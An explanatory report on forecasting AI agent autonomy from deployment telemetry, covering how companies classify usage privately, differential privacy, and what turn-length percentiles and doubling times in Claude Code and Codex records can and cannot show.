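# Using real deployment data to forecast growth in AI agent autonomy

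## What usage records can show about agent autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. Some people approve every action an agent takes, while others set it a task and come back an hour later. How much work will people let agents do unattended one or two years from now, and which measurements available today would help predict it?

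Deployment telemetry is one possible source of data for these forecasts. It consists of the records a product generates about its own use: run times, actions, permission settings, and labels assigned to the transcripts afterwards, usually by another language model. Customers can export the records of their own staff, but only the company behind a product can see every user's records, so outside forecasters depend on what companies choose to publish.

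*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of "agent". OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's general definition stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Logs don't directly show whether a system acted independently, so Anthropic's usage study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), uses the tool-based definition given above, which an analyst can check against the record. The boundary is still somewhat blurred. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, notes that some tool use happens in ordinary chat and some agentic work needs few tools.

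### One session, from request to result

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair a web shop. The right-hand column below follows Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation for the telemetry that Claude Code can export to a customer's own systems. (Anthropic's own operational telemetry is separate.)

| Time | What happens | What the record holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
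| 10:00:00 | The developer asks the agent to find out why a checkout test fails, and to fix it | Length of the prompt; its text stays hidden by default |
| 10:00:10 | The model responds with a command to run the tests | Model, tokens, cost and duration of the request |
| 10:00:20 | The developer picks "Yes, and don't ask again", and the tests run | Accepted, by the user; then duration and success or failure |
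| 10:01:10 | The agent reads a source file | Accepted, automatically |
| 10:02:00 | The agent proposes an edit, and the developer allows edits for the rest of the session | Accepted, by the user |
| 10:03:10 | The agent makes a second edit | Accepted, automatically |
| 10:03:30 | The agent reruns the tests, which pass | Accepted, automatically; duration and success |
| 10:04:00 | The agent writes a summary and stops | Length of the response |

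A tool call is one action an agent takes through a tool. The five tool calls in the table are two test runs, one file read and two edits. A shared identifier links all of these events to the prompt that triggered them.

The four minutes from the developer's message until the agent stops make up one turn. This turn ends because the agent has finished, but it would also end if the agent asked a question or the developer interrupted. The developer then asks for an extra test covering leap years. The agent writes it, runs it and stops after 90 seconds. This second turn adds two more tool calls. Together, the two turns form a session, which is a connected series of turns between one person and one agent.

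Of the seven tool calls, the developer approved two, and five went through automatically for three different reasons. The file read needed no permission because reading is harmless, the later test runs matched a standing rule, and the later edits relied on a grant for that session. Claude Code logs all five as "config" without recording which reason applied. An analyst who treats every automatic acceptance as a sign of trust would therefore count the harmless file read too.

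A single four-minute turn provides little evidence, but an analyst with records of a million turns can sort them by length and calculate percentiles. The median is the middle value. A tail percentile is a value that only a small share of turns exceed. For example, a thousand of the million turns are longer than the 99.9th percentile. Forecasters have a reason to study these longest turns, because many people may do next year what a few ambitious users do this year.

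That is a hypothesis. If it is right, the tail is a leading indicator, meaning that its changes come before changes in the quantity being forecast and help to predict them. For example, long runs among a few heavy users in spring might tend to precede longer runs among everyone else in autumn. But if the two merely rise together, as most things do in a growing industry, the tail adds nothing to a forecast made by extending the trend in the main series.

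### Capability and autonomy

Capability is what a model can do under test conditions. Autonomy is how much an agent works without human direction or oversight in a given deployment. Either can be high while the other is low. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, observe that an agent with excellent benchmark scores has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. An agent that can only call a calculator may still run unsupervised all day.

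Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. To show that the levels are design choices, they keep the agent's model, tools and computer the same and each time give it the same research question about how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*, who plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. A *collaborator* shares the work with the agent. The user edits the agent's draft plan, assigns it the reading, keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time. A *consultant* may not have that control. The agent plans and does the work, occasionally asking which literature to examine more closely, and the user can comment or pause it. The agent contacts an *approver* only when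 it reaches a login screen, lacks a key or needs approval for something consequential. An *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Scales like this are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five roles to help sort companies' in-house agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea work. The numbered levels of driving automation are a more familiar example.

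A person's role is hard to identify from telemetry alone. An operator who planned every step and an approver who planned nothing and sees one request an hour both click "Yes". The frequency of clicks helps to distinguish them, but an analyst would also want to read the conversation to see who proposed the plan and who changed it. People also switch roles partway through. The developer in the web shop started by granting permissions, but by the second turn had only the results to look at.

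Some researchers use "autonomy" differently. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) treats it as a capability boundary, the most complex class of tasks that an agent completes from start to finish with acceptable reliability. That is useful to measure, but under the definitions above it is capability, because it could double even if no user gave an agent more permissions.

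Feng and colleagues propose a test to find the least human involvement an agent needs. An evaluator first runs the agent on a benchmark with no help, then adds approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent passes a set threshold. Telemetry records the involvement the agent actually gets, to the extent that the product can log it. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the case where models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Forecasters need to know the size of this gap because autonomy can grow quickly without a new model if the gap is wide, as people change their habits and settings, but has to wait for more capable models if it is narrow.

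### The same model in two products

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision for developers, whereas Anthropic describes it as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The model contributes through whether it stops to ask questions, and users through what they permit and when they interrupt. The product sets the defaults, supplies the tools and determines how easy it is for users to stop watching the agent.

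The same model can produce different usage records in different products. In one hypothetical product, the user must approve every edit with a click, the agent has no terminal, and closing the window ends the run. In another, an automated check replaces the click, the agent can run and test its own code, and work continues on a server after the user leaves. The second product will log longer turns and fewer approvals. Even a user who trusted the model completely could not produce such a record in the first.

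Agent products usually share an underlying model with other products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agent products and reports that nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude and Gemini model families.

Products can differ widely in how long they work autonomously, even on similar tasks. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the search company Perplexity, matched sessions that began with near-identical queries in two of the company's products. Computer, the agent product, worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session, against 33 seconds for Search. The matching holds the task roughly constant, but not necessarily the model, so the comparison is between the products as a whole.

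Settings can also change autonomy within one product. Claude Code's permission modes range from Manual, where the user reviews every action, to bypassPermissions, an auto-approve setting, which means the agent acts without asking a person to permit each action. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, by default on most of the company's plans, an automated check would review each action, let safe ones through and block risky ones. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps. Approvals per session should fall after a change like that, and a forecaster who missed the announcement could easily attribute the fall to a better model or growing trust.

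### Whole sessions and single tool calls

AI companies observe agents through their own products, such as Claude Code and Codex, and through the requests that other firms' software sends to their models over a paid API (application programming interface).

A company can follow the work done in its own product from the first message to the last. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people this way, using methods that don't require researchers to read the conversations. According to Anthropic, the records from Cowork, another of its agent products, also show whether the user approved each action, rejected it, or had already given permission.

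OpenAI's equivalent is the Codex study by Johnston and colleagues. Codex arranges turns in threads, and one person can have several threads running at once. Johnston and colleagues treat agents as concurrent when turns in different threads overlap by more than 30 seconds. To measure run time, they add up the completed exchanges with the model, including gaps of up to 30 minutes. They drop longer gaps because these often mean that the agent is waiting for a person, but a 20-minute wait for someone to return from a meeting could still count as run time. They also sum overlapping turns, so one user's agents can total more than 24 hours of run time in a day.

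These choices matter because the older measures of use are becoming outdated. Johnston and colleagues expect counts of active users, chats and messages to become less informative as agents spread. For example, a single message can start a four-minute repair or a four-hour one.

API records are much more fragmentary. Suppose the web-shop developer had used another firm's coding tool, built on Claude. Anthropic would see the seven tool calls in separate requests. Each request comes with context, including the conversation up to that point, so an analyst could still work out that a particular call edits a checkout test. But Anthropic has no reliable way to join independent requests into sessions, so it could not tell how long the turn lasted or how the seven calls added up to a finished job. It also would not see any human review inside the other firm's software, so the agent might look more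 autonomous than it was.

API data has the advantage of covering thousands of customers with very different agents, whereas people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software engineering. But how well a sample reflects that variety depends on what is counted. In a random sample of tool calls, an agent that makes two hundred edits has two hundred times the weight of one that sends a single email.

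### Four signals and a benchmark

Forecasters can draw four main signals from usage records. Two of them are run length, which is the time an agent works before it stops, and oversight behaviour, which covers approvals, interruptions and the agent's questions to the user. A product's event log can supply most of the data for both.

The other two, task length and success, require interpretation. The log of the web-shop session shows that the tests passed, but not whether the developer was satisfied or how long a person would have needed for the same repair. To estimate these, companies use a transcript classifier, a language model that reads a record of use and assigns a label or an estimate. Classifiers also sort sessions by kind of work and can estimate who made the decisions during a session.

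A forecast of unattended work needs several of these measures at once, since each can mislead on its own. An agent can run for three hours because a test suite is slow. A user can auto-approve everything and still watch the screen throughout. A capable agent may finish a hard task in two minutes, which looks the same as an easy task in a chart of run lengths.

The best-known alternative to all four is a benchmark measure called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the results page of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, defines it as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. People often take the time horizon to be how long an agent can work alone, but METR explicitly rejects this reading because the hours describe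 the difficulty of the task. If an expert would have needed an hour to repair the web shop, the job is a one-hour task on METR's scale, even though the telemetry shows a turn of four minutes.

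## How companies analyse usage without reading conversations

Analysts can measure how long an agent runs from timestamps alone, but they need the conversation to find out what the agent was doing or whether it succeeded. Conversations can contain unreleased code, client names and medical details, so AI companies have a language model read them and show their researchers only counts and short descriptions of groups of conversations. Companies can study millions of sessions this way, but the method tends to hide rare behaviour, which is a problem for anyone looking for early signs of greater autonomy.

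### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system that much of Anthropic's usage research relies on. Suppose the web-shop repair is one of 100,000 sessions in a sample.

A model first extracts attributes, or facets, from each session. For example, the facet for the user's task might be "fix a failing checkout test in an online shop". The model is instructed to leave out private information, so the shop's name should not appear. Software can count some facets, such as the number of turns, without a model.

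Clio then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. It starts with a provisional centre for each group and assigns each session to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats the assignment and the move. The web-shop repair should end up among other sessions about broken tests.

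Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The account minimum is needed because one person could have a thousand conversations about the same secret project. For each remaining group, a model writes a title and a summary, again without private details. Another model removes any group whose summary still reveals something private. Finally, Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.

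Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so large samples are fairly cheap to analyse.

The 94% figure measures accuracy on the topics of synthetic chats, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on harder judgements, such as whether an agent overstepped its instructions. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing the published accuracy figures for judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, which the original tests did not cover.

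### What has changed since 2024

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. Researchers can ask open-ended questions, whose answers the system groups as before, or multiple-choice and numeric questions, whose answers it tallies. Anthropic recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring how common something is, because two runs on the same data produce different groups. If a group called "debugging tests" shrinks by a fifth between two reports, people may be debugging less, or the system may have grouped the answers differently.

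Anthropic has also changed how it samples conversations for the Economic Index, its report series on how people use Claude. Earlier editions each relied on a seven-day sample, but for the June 2026 edition Anthropic sampled conversations every day. A single week can be misleading, since tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The daily data also show that personal use of chat and Cowork rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

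A continuous series lets an analyst separate seasonal swings from growth and check whether a jump coincides with a new model or default setting. Outsiders can do this less well because the data released with the report are monthly totals.

In a spring 2026 pilot, research teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers never saw the conversations, and Anthropic reviewed every description of a group of conversations before sharing it. Each study used its own random sample from a fixed period. Researchers could therefore repeat a study to see whether users as a whole are delegating more, but they couldn't track changes in how much individual users delegate.

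### OpenAI's pipeline for Codex

OpenAI's Codex study relies mainly on fixed categories. Johnston and colleagues used automated classifiers to sort each request into a two-level list of tasks, based on the result the user asked for. A separate classifier labelled each request as the work of a developer, a general knowledge worker or a personal user. The researchers then gave each user the label that appeared most often in that user's requests over the previous 30 days.

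Johnston and colleagues sampled 3% of users to track growth by type of user and 4% to compare tasks. To estimate how long a task would take a human, they used 0.1% of individual accounts, drawn only from people who had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data. These people may use agents differently from other users.

For users in organisations, a small model, GPT-5 mini, inferred each person's department, seniority and likelihood of managing others from their job title alone. This worked only at firms with good records of job titles. At the median such firm, OpenAI had titles for 84% of workers.

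Fixed categories make months easier to compare, since "code validation" means the same thing in May as in June if OpenAI keeps the same classifier. But someone has to think of the categories beforehand. A use of agents that nobody anticipated would probably land in "other", which Johnston and colleagues left out when they calculated task shares. Clio's open-ended groups can reveal such a use, but only once its group reaches the minimum size.

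### Checking the labels

If nobody is allowed to read the sessions, researchers have to test the classifiers indirectly. The most independent evidence comes from records the product creates automatically. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic used a model to label each session by kind of work and compared the labels with a log of whether any lines of code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes.

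That result limits one kind of error. It doesn't show how many sessions with code changes received some other label, and many labels, such as who came up with the plan, can't be checked against the logs. Anthropic also compared its classifiers with a stronger model, and the two agreed on most sessions. This is weaker evidence, because two models can make the same mistake.

Companies can also check a classifier's labels against what they know about their own staff. Johnston and colleagues compared the labels for a small sample of OpenAI employees with their job titles in personnel records. The classifier labelled over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers. For its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic checked some labels against internal data. When the classifier found no human involved in a tool call, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes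 found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Employees of AI companies are not typical users, however, and a classifier that works on their sessions may do worse on a beginner's.

People can read the conversations in public datasets and check the labels themselves. Anthropic illustrated its labels with paraphrased sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding-agent sessions from open-source developers. The outside researchers in the 2026 pilot tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

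The wording of a question can create a finding by itself. A model asked to name a problem in every conversation will name one, however trivial, unless it can also answer "nothing notable". Forecasters should therefore check the exact question behind a chart, including the answers the model could choose from.

Even a good classifier can distort the measured trend in a rare behaviour. Suppose that 0.5% of sessions run unattended, and that a classifier catches 90% of these but also mislabels 1% of all other sessions as unattended. It will label about 1.4% of sessions as unattended, and more than two thirds of those labels will be wrong. If the true share then doubles to 1%, the measured share will rise only to about 1.9%, an increase of about 31%. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this, which is a good reason for companies to publish them.

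### Minimum group sizes and rare uses

Minimum group sizes protect people whose use of AI is unusual enough to identify them. But new kinds of autonomy also start as unusual uses, so these minimums hide early adopters from forecasters.

A hypothetical example shows the delay. A company samples 1% of sessions and publishes only groups with at least 50 accounts. Two hundred people start letting agents negotiate purchases unattended, and each has one session in the sampling period. About two of them will appear in the sample. If the number of people doing this doubles every month, it will take between four and five months to reach about 5,000, enough for the group to meet the minimum. Raising the minimum to 500 accounts would add more than three months. Sampling 10% of sessions instead of 1% would shorten the delay by about the same amount.

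Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify people from the pilot's results. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users "substantially" in future studies. A forecaster comparing reports from before and after that change could mistake its effect for a decline in niche uses.

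Anthropic merges some small groups instead of dropping them, so a combined group may contain quite different activities. Dropping a category doesn't always hide it either. If a table covers 100 conversations and lists 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, a reader can work out that the remaining conversation had high frustration.

For API traffic, Anthropic requires each group to include a minimum number of customers as well as a minimum number of tool calls. A firm running ten thousand unattended agents would still count as one customer, so its use would not appear as a separate group.

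A percentile of run time largely avoids this problem. The company needs only the start and stop times of each turn, and the resulting figure doesn't reveal what anyone asked. If the 200 early adopters run their agents for hours, they may lengthen the tail long before they form a group large enough to publish. But an analyst can't tell them apart from developers with slow test suites without going back to the transcripts, where the minimums apply again.

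### Differential privacy

Clio's privacy protection depends partly on models following instructions, such as to leave out names. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Urania* that this approach may work less well with future models and is hard to express as an exact guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio, found that it could leak private facts despite its layered protections, and argued for formal guarantees.

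Differential privacy is a guarantee of that kind. It limits how much any one record can affect what a company publishes. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. An analysis M, which includes some randomness, is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. When ε = 1 and a second parameter, δ (delta), is 0, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the extra record as without it. A δ above 0 allows a small additional difference in probability.

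To publish a count this way, a company can add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the most that one record can change the count, divided by ε. If each account counts once and ε is 1, the scale is 1 and the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4. The noise stays within 3 of zero about 95% of the time. A count of 10,000 would usually be published as a number between 9,997 and 10,003, which makes no practical difference, but a count of 5 would usually be published as anything from 2 to 8. A rise from 5 to 8 the next month could easily be noise.

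Counting each account only once matters a lot for agents because the heaviest users have so many sessions. If one account could add 50 sessions to a count, the noise would have to be 50 times larger to protect that account equally well, with a standard deviation of about 71. Regular publication also requires more noise, because an account that is active every week contributes to all 52 weekly counts in a year. Under the simplest accounting, keeping ε at 1 for the whole year would require noise with a standard deviation of about 74 in each week's count, even if the account counted only once a week.

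Urania, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google, applies differential privacy to a pipeline much like Clio's. It uses a differentially private method to find the centres of groups of conversations, adds noise to the group sizes, and skips any group whose noisy size is below a threshold. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a preset list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summary receives only the most frequent keywords. Finding the centres, measuring the group sizes and counting the keywords each use part of a total privacy budget. Writing the summary uses none of it because it relies only on already protected results.

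Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. Their total ε was at most 0.04, so including a given conversation could make any result at most about 4% more likely. Random sampling helps to reach such low values because a conversation that might not be in the sample has less influence on the result. But the guarantee applies to single conversations rather than whole accounts. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, the combined ε could be as high as 4, so including all of them could make a result up to about 55 times more likely.

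Rare uses were still hard to study with differential privacy. Tucker-Ray and colleagues excluded groups of fewer than 50 conversations, and the added noise prevented precise comparisons of the language people used in different categories. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) note that private methods for discovering categories can miss those whose counts fall below the privacy threshold. They use a model to propose additional categories from general knowledge, without consulting the records.

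Forecasters could borrow this idea by listing in advance the uses they want to watch, such as agents that spend money without approval. A category name chosen in advance reveals nothing about any user, so a company could publish a noisy count for it from the start. The count would be nearly useless at 5 but informative by 50, and the company would not have to wait for an algorithm to discover the group. The list could not include uses that nobody has imagined.

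### Linking API requests into sessions

Anthropic can connect sessions to accounts within its own products. For the June 2026 Economic Index, it linked about 9,700 survey responses to the respondents' usage, sampling up to 20 sessions per person. It cannot do the same for agents that other firms build on its API, because their requests arrive unlinked. Anthropic has called for research across the industry on how to link these requests while preserving privacy.

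A company could conceivably group requests into sessions by matching their text. Each request usually includes the conversation so far, so a request that repeats an earlier one and adds a new step probably belongs to the same session. But this could fail when the customer's software shortens the history or splits a job among several agents. Two separate runs that start from the same template could also look like one.

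Better matching would create privacy problems. A day of linked tool calls might reveal a firm's unreleased product or one employee's working habits, even though a single call that edits a test reveals little. The model company would also have to keep some trace of each request long enough to compare it with later ones. Customers could instead attach a random session number to each request, which would expire when the job ends. The model company would then not need to match text, but this would work only if many customers took part and defined a session in the same way.

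## How long agents run before stopping

Anthropic times each turn in Claude Code from when Claude starts working until it stops. This elapsed time includes any minutes the agent spends waiting for a test suite to finish.

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in the months before Anthropic's February 2026 study, varying only between 40 and 55 seconds. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

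Anthropic focused on the longest turns, which it takes as a sign of where autonomy is heading, because a flat median is expected when a product is growing fast. New users are inexperienced and tend to give the agent less freedom, so they can hold the median down while established users delegate more.

The longest runs became slightly shorter from mid-January, and the study puts them at about 42 minutes when comparing them with benchmarks. Anthropic suggests two causes: the user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, read the chart as showing a rebound after the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

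Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only cause of the autumn rise, because the curve climbed smoothly instead of jumping at each release. This is fairly weak evidence, since a rise caused entirely by better models could also look smooth. People don't all switch to a new model on the day it comes out, and they may need weeks to learn which larger jobs it can handle.

### The implied doubling time

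If a quantity grows exponentially by a factor r over a time t, its doubling time is

T = t × ln 2 / ln r.

An increase from 25 to 45 minutes is a factor of 1.8. Late September to early January is about 3.3 months, so the doubling time T is about 3.9 months. The published values are "under 25" and "over 45", so the true growth factor was somewhat larger and the doubling time shorter. With endpoints of 24 and 47 minutes, for example, the doubling time would be 3.4 months.

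The choice of end date matters much more. The doubling time is about six months when measured from late September to mid-February, with 42 minutes as the final value. The six extra weeks of data lengthen it by more than half. A forecaster using the four-month figure in early January would have predicted about 57 minutes for mid-February.

Two points also can't show whether growth is exponential. A straight line through the same endpoints rises by six minutes a month and stays close to the exponential curve for the first few months. Anthropic's chart has many more points, but each is a seven-day average, so neighbouring points share six days of data, and a hundred daily values contain only about fourteen separate weeks.

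Sampling noise is probably a minor problem for Anthropic, which has millions of turns of data. The larger uncertainty is whether the mix of users and tasks changed between the start and end of the series. "About four months" is a reasonable description of that autumn, but a forecast shouldn't treat it as a measured constant.

### Figures from other records

Later figures come from Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analytics vendor's study of Claude Code telemetry that runs into late April 2026. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) released a smaller dataset from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. *CacheWise* (2026), a paper on serving coding agents efficiently, reports the length of whole sessions.

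| Source | What the clock covers | Middle | Tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | One turn, from start to stop | Median about 45 seconds | 99.9th percentile over 45 minutes at its January peak |
| Jellyfish Research | Time between human inputs, counted in minutes, with idle gaps | Median 1 minute | 99th percentile 27 minutes, 99.9th percentile 94 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues | One request, from user message to final response | Mean 4.3 minutes | 90th percentile over 6.4 minutes |
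| *CacheWise* | A whole session | Median 36 minutes | Over 2.6 hours |

Jellyfish Research's 94 minutes can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 45, because Jellyfish studied different users and measured time differently. The two figures roughly fit a four-month doubling time, which would have predicted about 87 minutes by late April, but Jellyfish's own series doesn't show that growth. For Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile held steady at roughly 70 to 100 minutes. For Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90.

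Jellyfish Research interprets the spike as evidence that the newer model lets agents run longer. But a few early adopters could have caused it, and by late April the two models were back in the same range.

The figures in the middle column can also mislead. Jellyfish Research adds one minute to the gap between a turn's first and last active minute, so the lowest value it can record is one minute. Its median of one minute is therefore compatible with Anthropic's 45 seconds. The mean is 4.3 minutes, partly because a few very long requests raise it. The median request in that dataset needed two tool calls, while the mean was 10.8.

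Measuring turn length also requires a rule for when a turn ends. SyFI, the group that hosts the TraceLab data, documents that it measures from the user's message to the agent's last output before the next request, including tool waits but excluding the time the person takes to reply. If the user sends a message while the agent is still working, the agent receives it along with the next tool result, and Zhu and colleagues count the step that follows as triggered by the tool. An analyst who ended turns only at user-triggered steps would therefore record a run the user had steered as one long unattended run.

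Session length is a poor measure of how long an agent runs before stopping, because it can include time when the user is away. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined a day of records from three applications, including 35,037 coding-agent sessions, and found that sessions are idle for far longer than they execute.

Outsiders can't easily reproduce the extreme percentiles from public data. TraceLab contains roughly 39,000 requests, so only about 39 lie above the 99.9th percentile, and one developer's unusual week could shift that percentile.

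### OpenAI's daily totals

In OpenAI's Codex study, Johnston and colleagues total each user's agent run time over a day, including gaps of up to 30 minutes and leaving out longer ones entirely. If an agent works for 10 minutes, waits 25 minutes for tests and works for another 10, the total is 45 minutes. If the tests take 35 minutes, the total falls to 20. A slower tool can therefore raise recorded run time, but cut it sharply once the wait exceeds 30 minutes.

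On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex that day had turns running for a total of 2.5 hours. That total could be three turns of 50 minutes or 200 turns of 45 seconds. At the 99th percentile, employees had recently averaged about 71 hours of turns a day, up nearly 88% since 7 April. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the same group as regularly exceeding 60 hours.

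Overlapping turns all count in full, so three agents running around the clock produce 72 hours a day, as do nine agents running through an eight-hour working day. A turn counts entirely towards the day it began, even if it finishes the next morning.

The 88% rise implies a doubling time of about ten weeks, but this estimate again uses only the first and last values. The rise could reflect longer turns, more turns or more agents at once. OpenAI staff also have no limits on their AI use, so they have little reason to limit run time. Outside the company, the 99th percentile started much lower and rose by about 25% among users on business and enterprise plans and about 50% among those on personal plans.

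Johnston and colleagues report parallel use separately, as each user's peak number of simultaneous agents in the week before 11 June:

| Users | Never ran two agents at once | Other figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal plans | 63.9% | Most of the rest peaked at two |
| Business and enterprise plans | 67.4% | Most of the rest peaked at two |
| OpenAI employees | 10.7% | 28.6% peaked at five or more |

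Peak counts can overstate parallel use, because someone whose turns overlapped for only 40 seconds counts as a parallel user for the whole week. But the gap between OpenAI and its customers is too wide for that rule to explain, and it suggests that much of the 71 hours comes from people running several agents at once.

### What changes run time without changing autonomy

Faster models shorten turns. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast as the regular version. If a 40-minute turn is half model output and half tool use, Fast Mode cuts it to 28 minutes, even though the user is no more involved than before.

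Subagents, extra agents that the main agent starts, have a similar effect. Three ten-minute subtasks take ten minutes in parallel instead of half an hour in sequence. But people can respond by handing over bigger jobs. rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* describes a single prompt that ran for 23 hours with 22 long-lived subagents.

By contrast, slow tools lengthen runs. In the TraceLab data, tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of tool time. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another resumed every ten minutes to check something and produced no output.

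In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed one night of work on an iPhone app. A managing agent directed a series of other agents, which built 11 features in 14.6 hours. The model was working for 26% of that time, just under four hours, and the rest went to tools and idle waiting. After some changes to the setup, the next run produced twice as many features. If Blahunka had asked for the same 11 features again, the run might have taken half as long with no change in the agents' autonomy.

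Turns can even get shorter when an agent gains autonomy, because their measured length includes time spent waiting for permission. If an agent asks to run a command while the developer is away, the wait might add ten minutes to the turn. Auto-approve removes that wait. Claude Code's switch to automated checks by default in August 2026 could have shortened some turns this way while letting others run much further.

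These series leave out some of the most independent agents. Anthropic's covers only interactive sessions, and Johnston and colleagues exclude turns run by batch scripts. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a computer that starts Claude Code five times a day to fix bugs and build features across eight projects, with Holloran reviewing the results afterwards. If more people move their longest jobs into scheduled runs like these, the longest interactive runs could get shorter while unattended work grows.

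The turn may also become a less useful unit of measurement. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide when to act across many sessions. An agent that wakes itself for five minutes every hour could count as 24 short turns a day or as one turn that never ends.

### Does the tail describe only extreme users?

The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose, but the typical turn length hardly changed between September and January. "Agents are working for longer" was therefore true only of a small share of use, and critics can fairly object that one turn in a thousand is a small basis for a claim about how people use agents.

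Even though long turns are rare, many users could have one occasionally. Someone who sends 50 messages every working day sends a thousand in four weeks, and would have one long turn a month if these were spread evenly across users. The long turns could equally come from a few enthusiasts who each have several a day. The percentile is the same in both cases, but counting the separate accounts behind the longest turns would distinguish them.

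Agents also get work done during the longest turns, rather than only waiting. Jellyfish Research found an average of 0.40 commits, or saved sets of code changes, in turns above the 99.9th percentile, against 0.02 in turns below the 90th. That is 20 times as many commits, but these turns last far more than 20 times as long as a typical one, so output per minute is probably lower.

It is harder to tell whether other users will follow the heaviest ones. Inside OpenAI, lower percentiles of daily run time grew proportionally faster than the top, so growth wasn't confined to the heaviest users, but this doesn't show that their run times rose first. In Anthropic's data, only the tail of the distribution changed, although an influx of new users could have hidden a change among existing ones. The tail is good evidence of what some people already let agents do, but it hasn't yet been shown to predict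 ordinary use.

### Step limits in production agents

Coding tools are unusually well suited to long runs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed people who build agents for fields such as finance, technology and corporate services. Of 60 agents in production or pilot use, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five.

Counting steps has an advantage over measuring minutes because a faster model or a slow test suite doesn't change the count. It also makes the difference between production and coding agents look smaller, since most coding requests are short too. The first turn of the web-shop repair involved five tool calls and would fit within a ten-step limit. In the TraceLab data, the median request had one step triggered by a tool result, and the 90th percentile had 20. The production agents seem to lack this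 long tail, but a survey with one answer per system can't show how a system's runs vary.

The 68% is also imprecise. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and the researchers recruited this one largely through their own networks and events. The survey closed in October 2025, so it describes agents built on models that are now more than a year old. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

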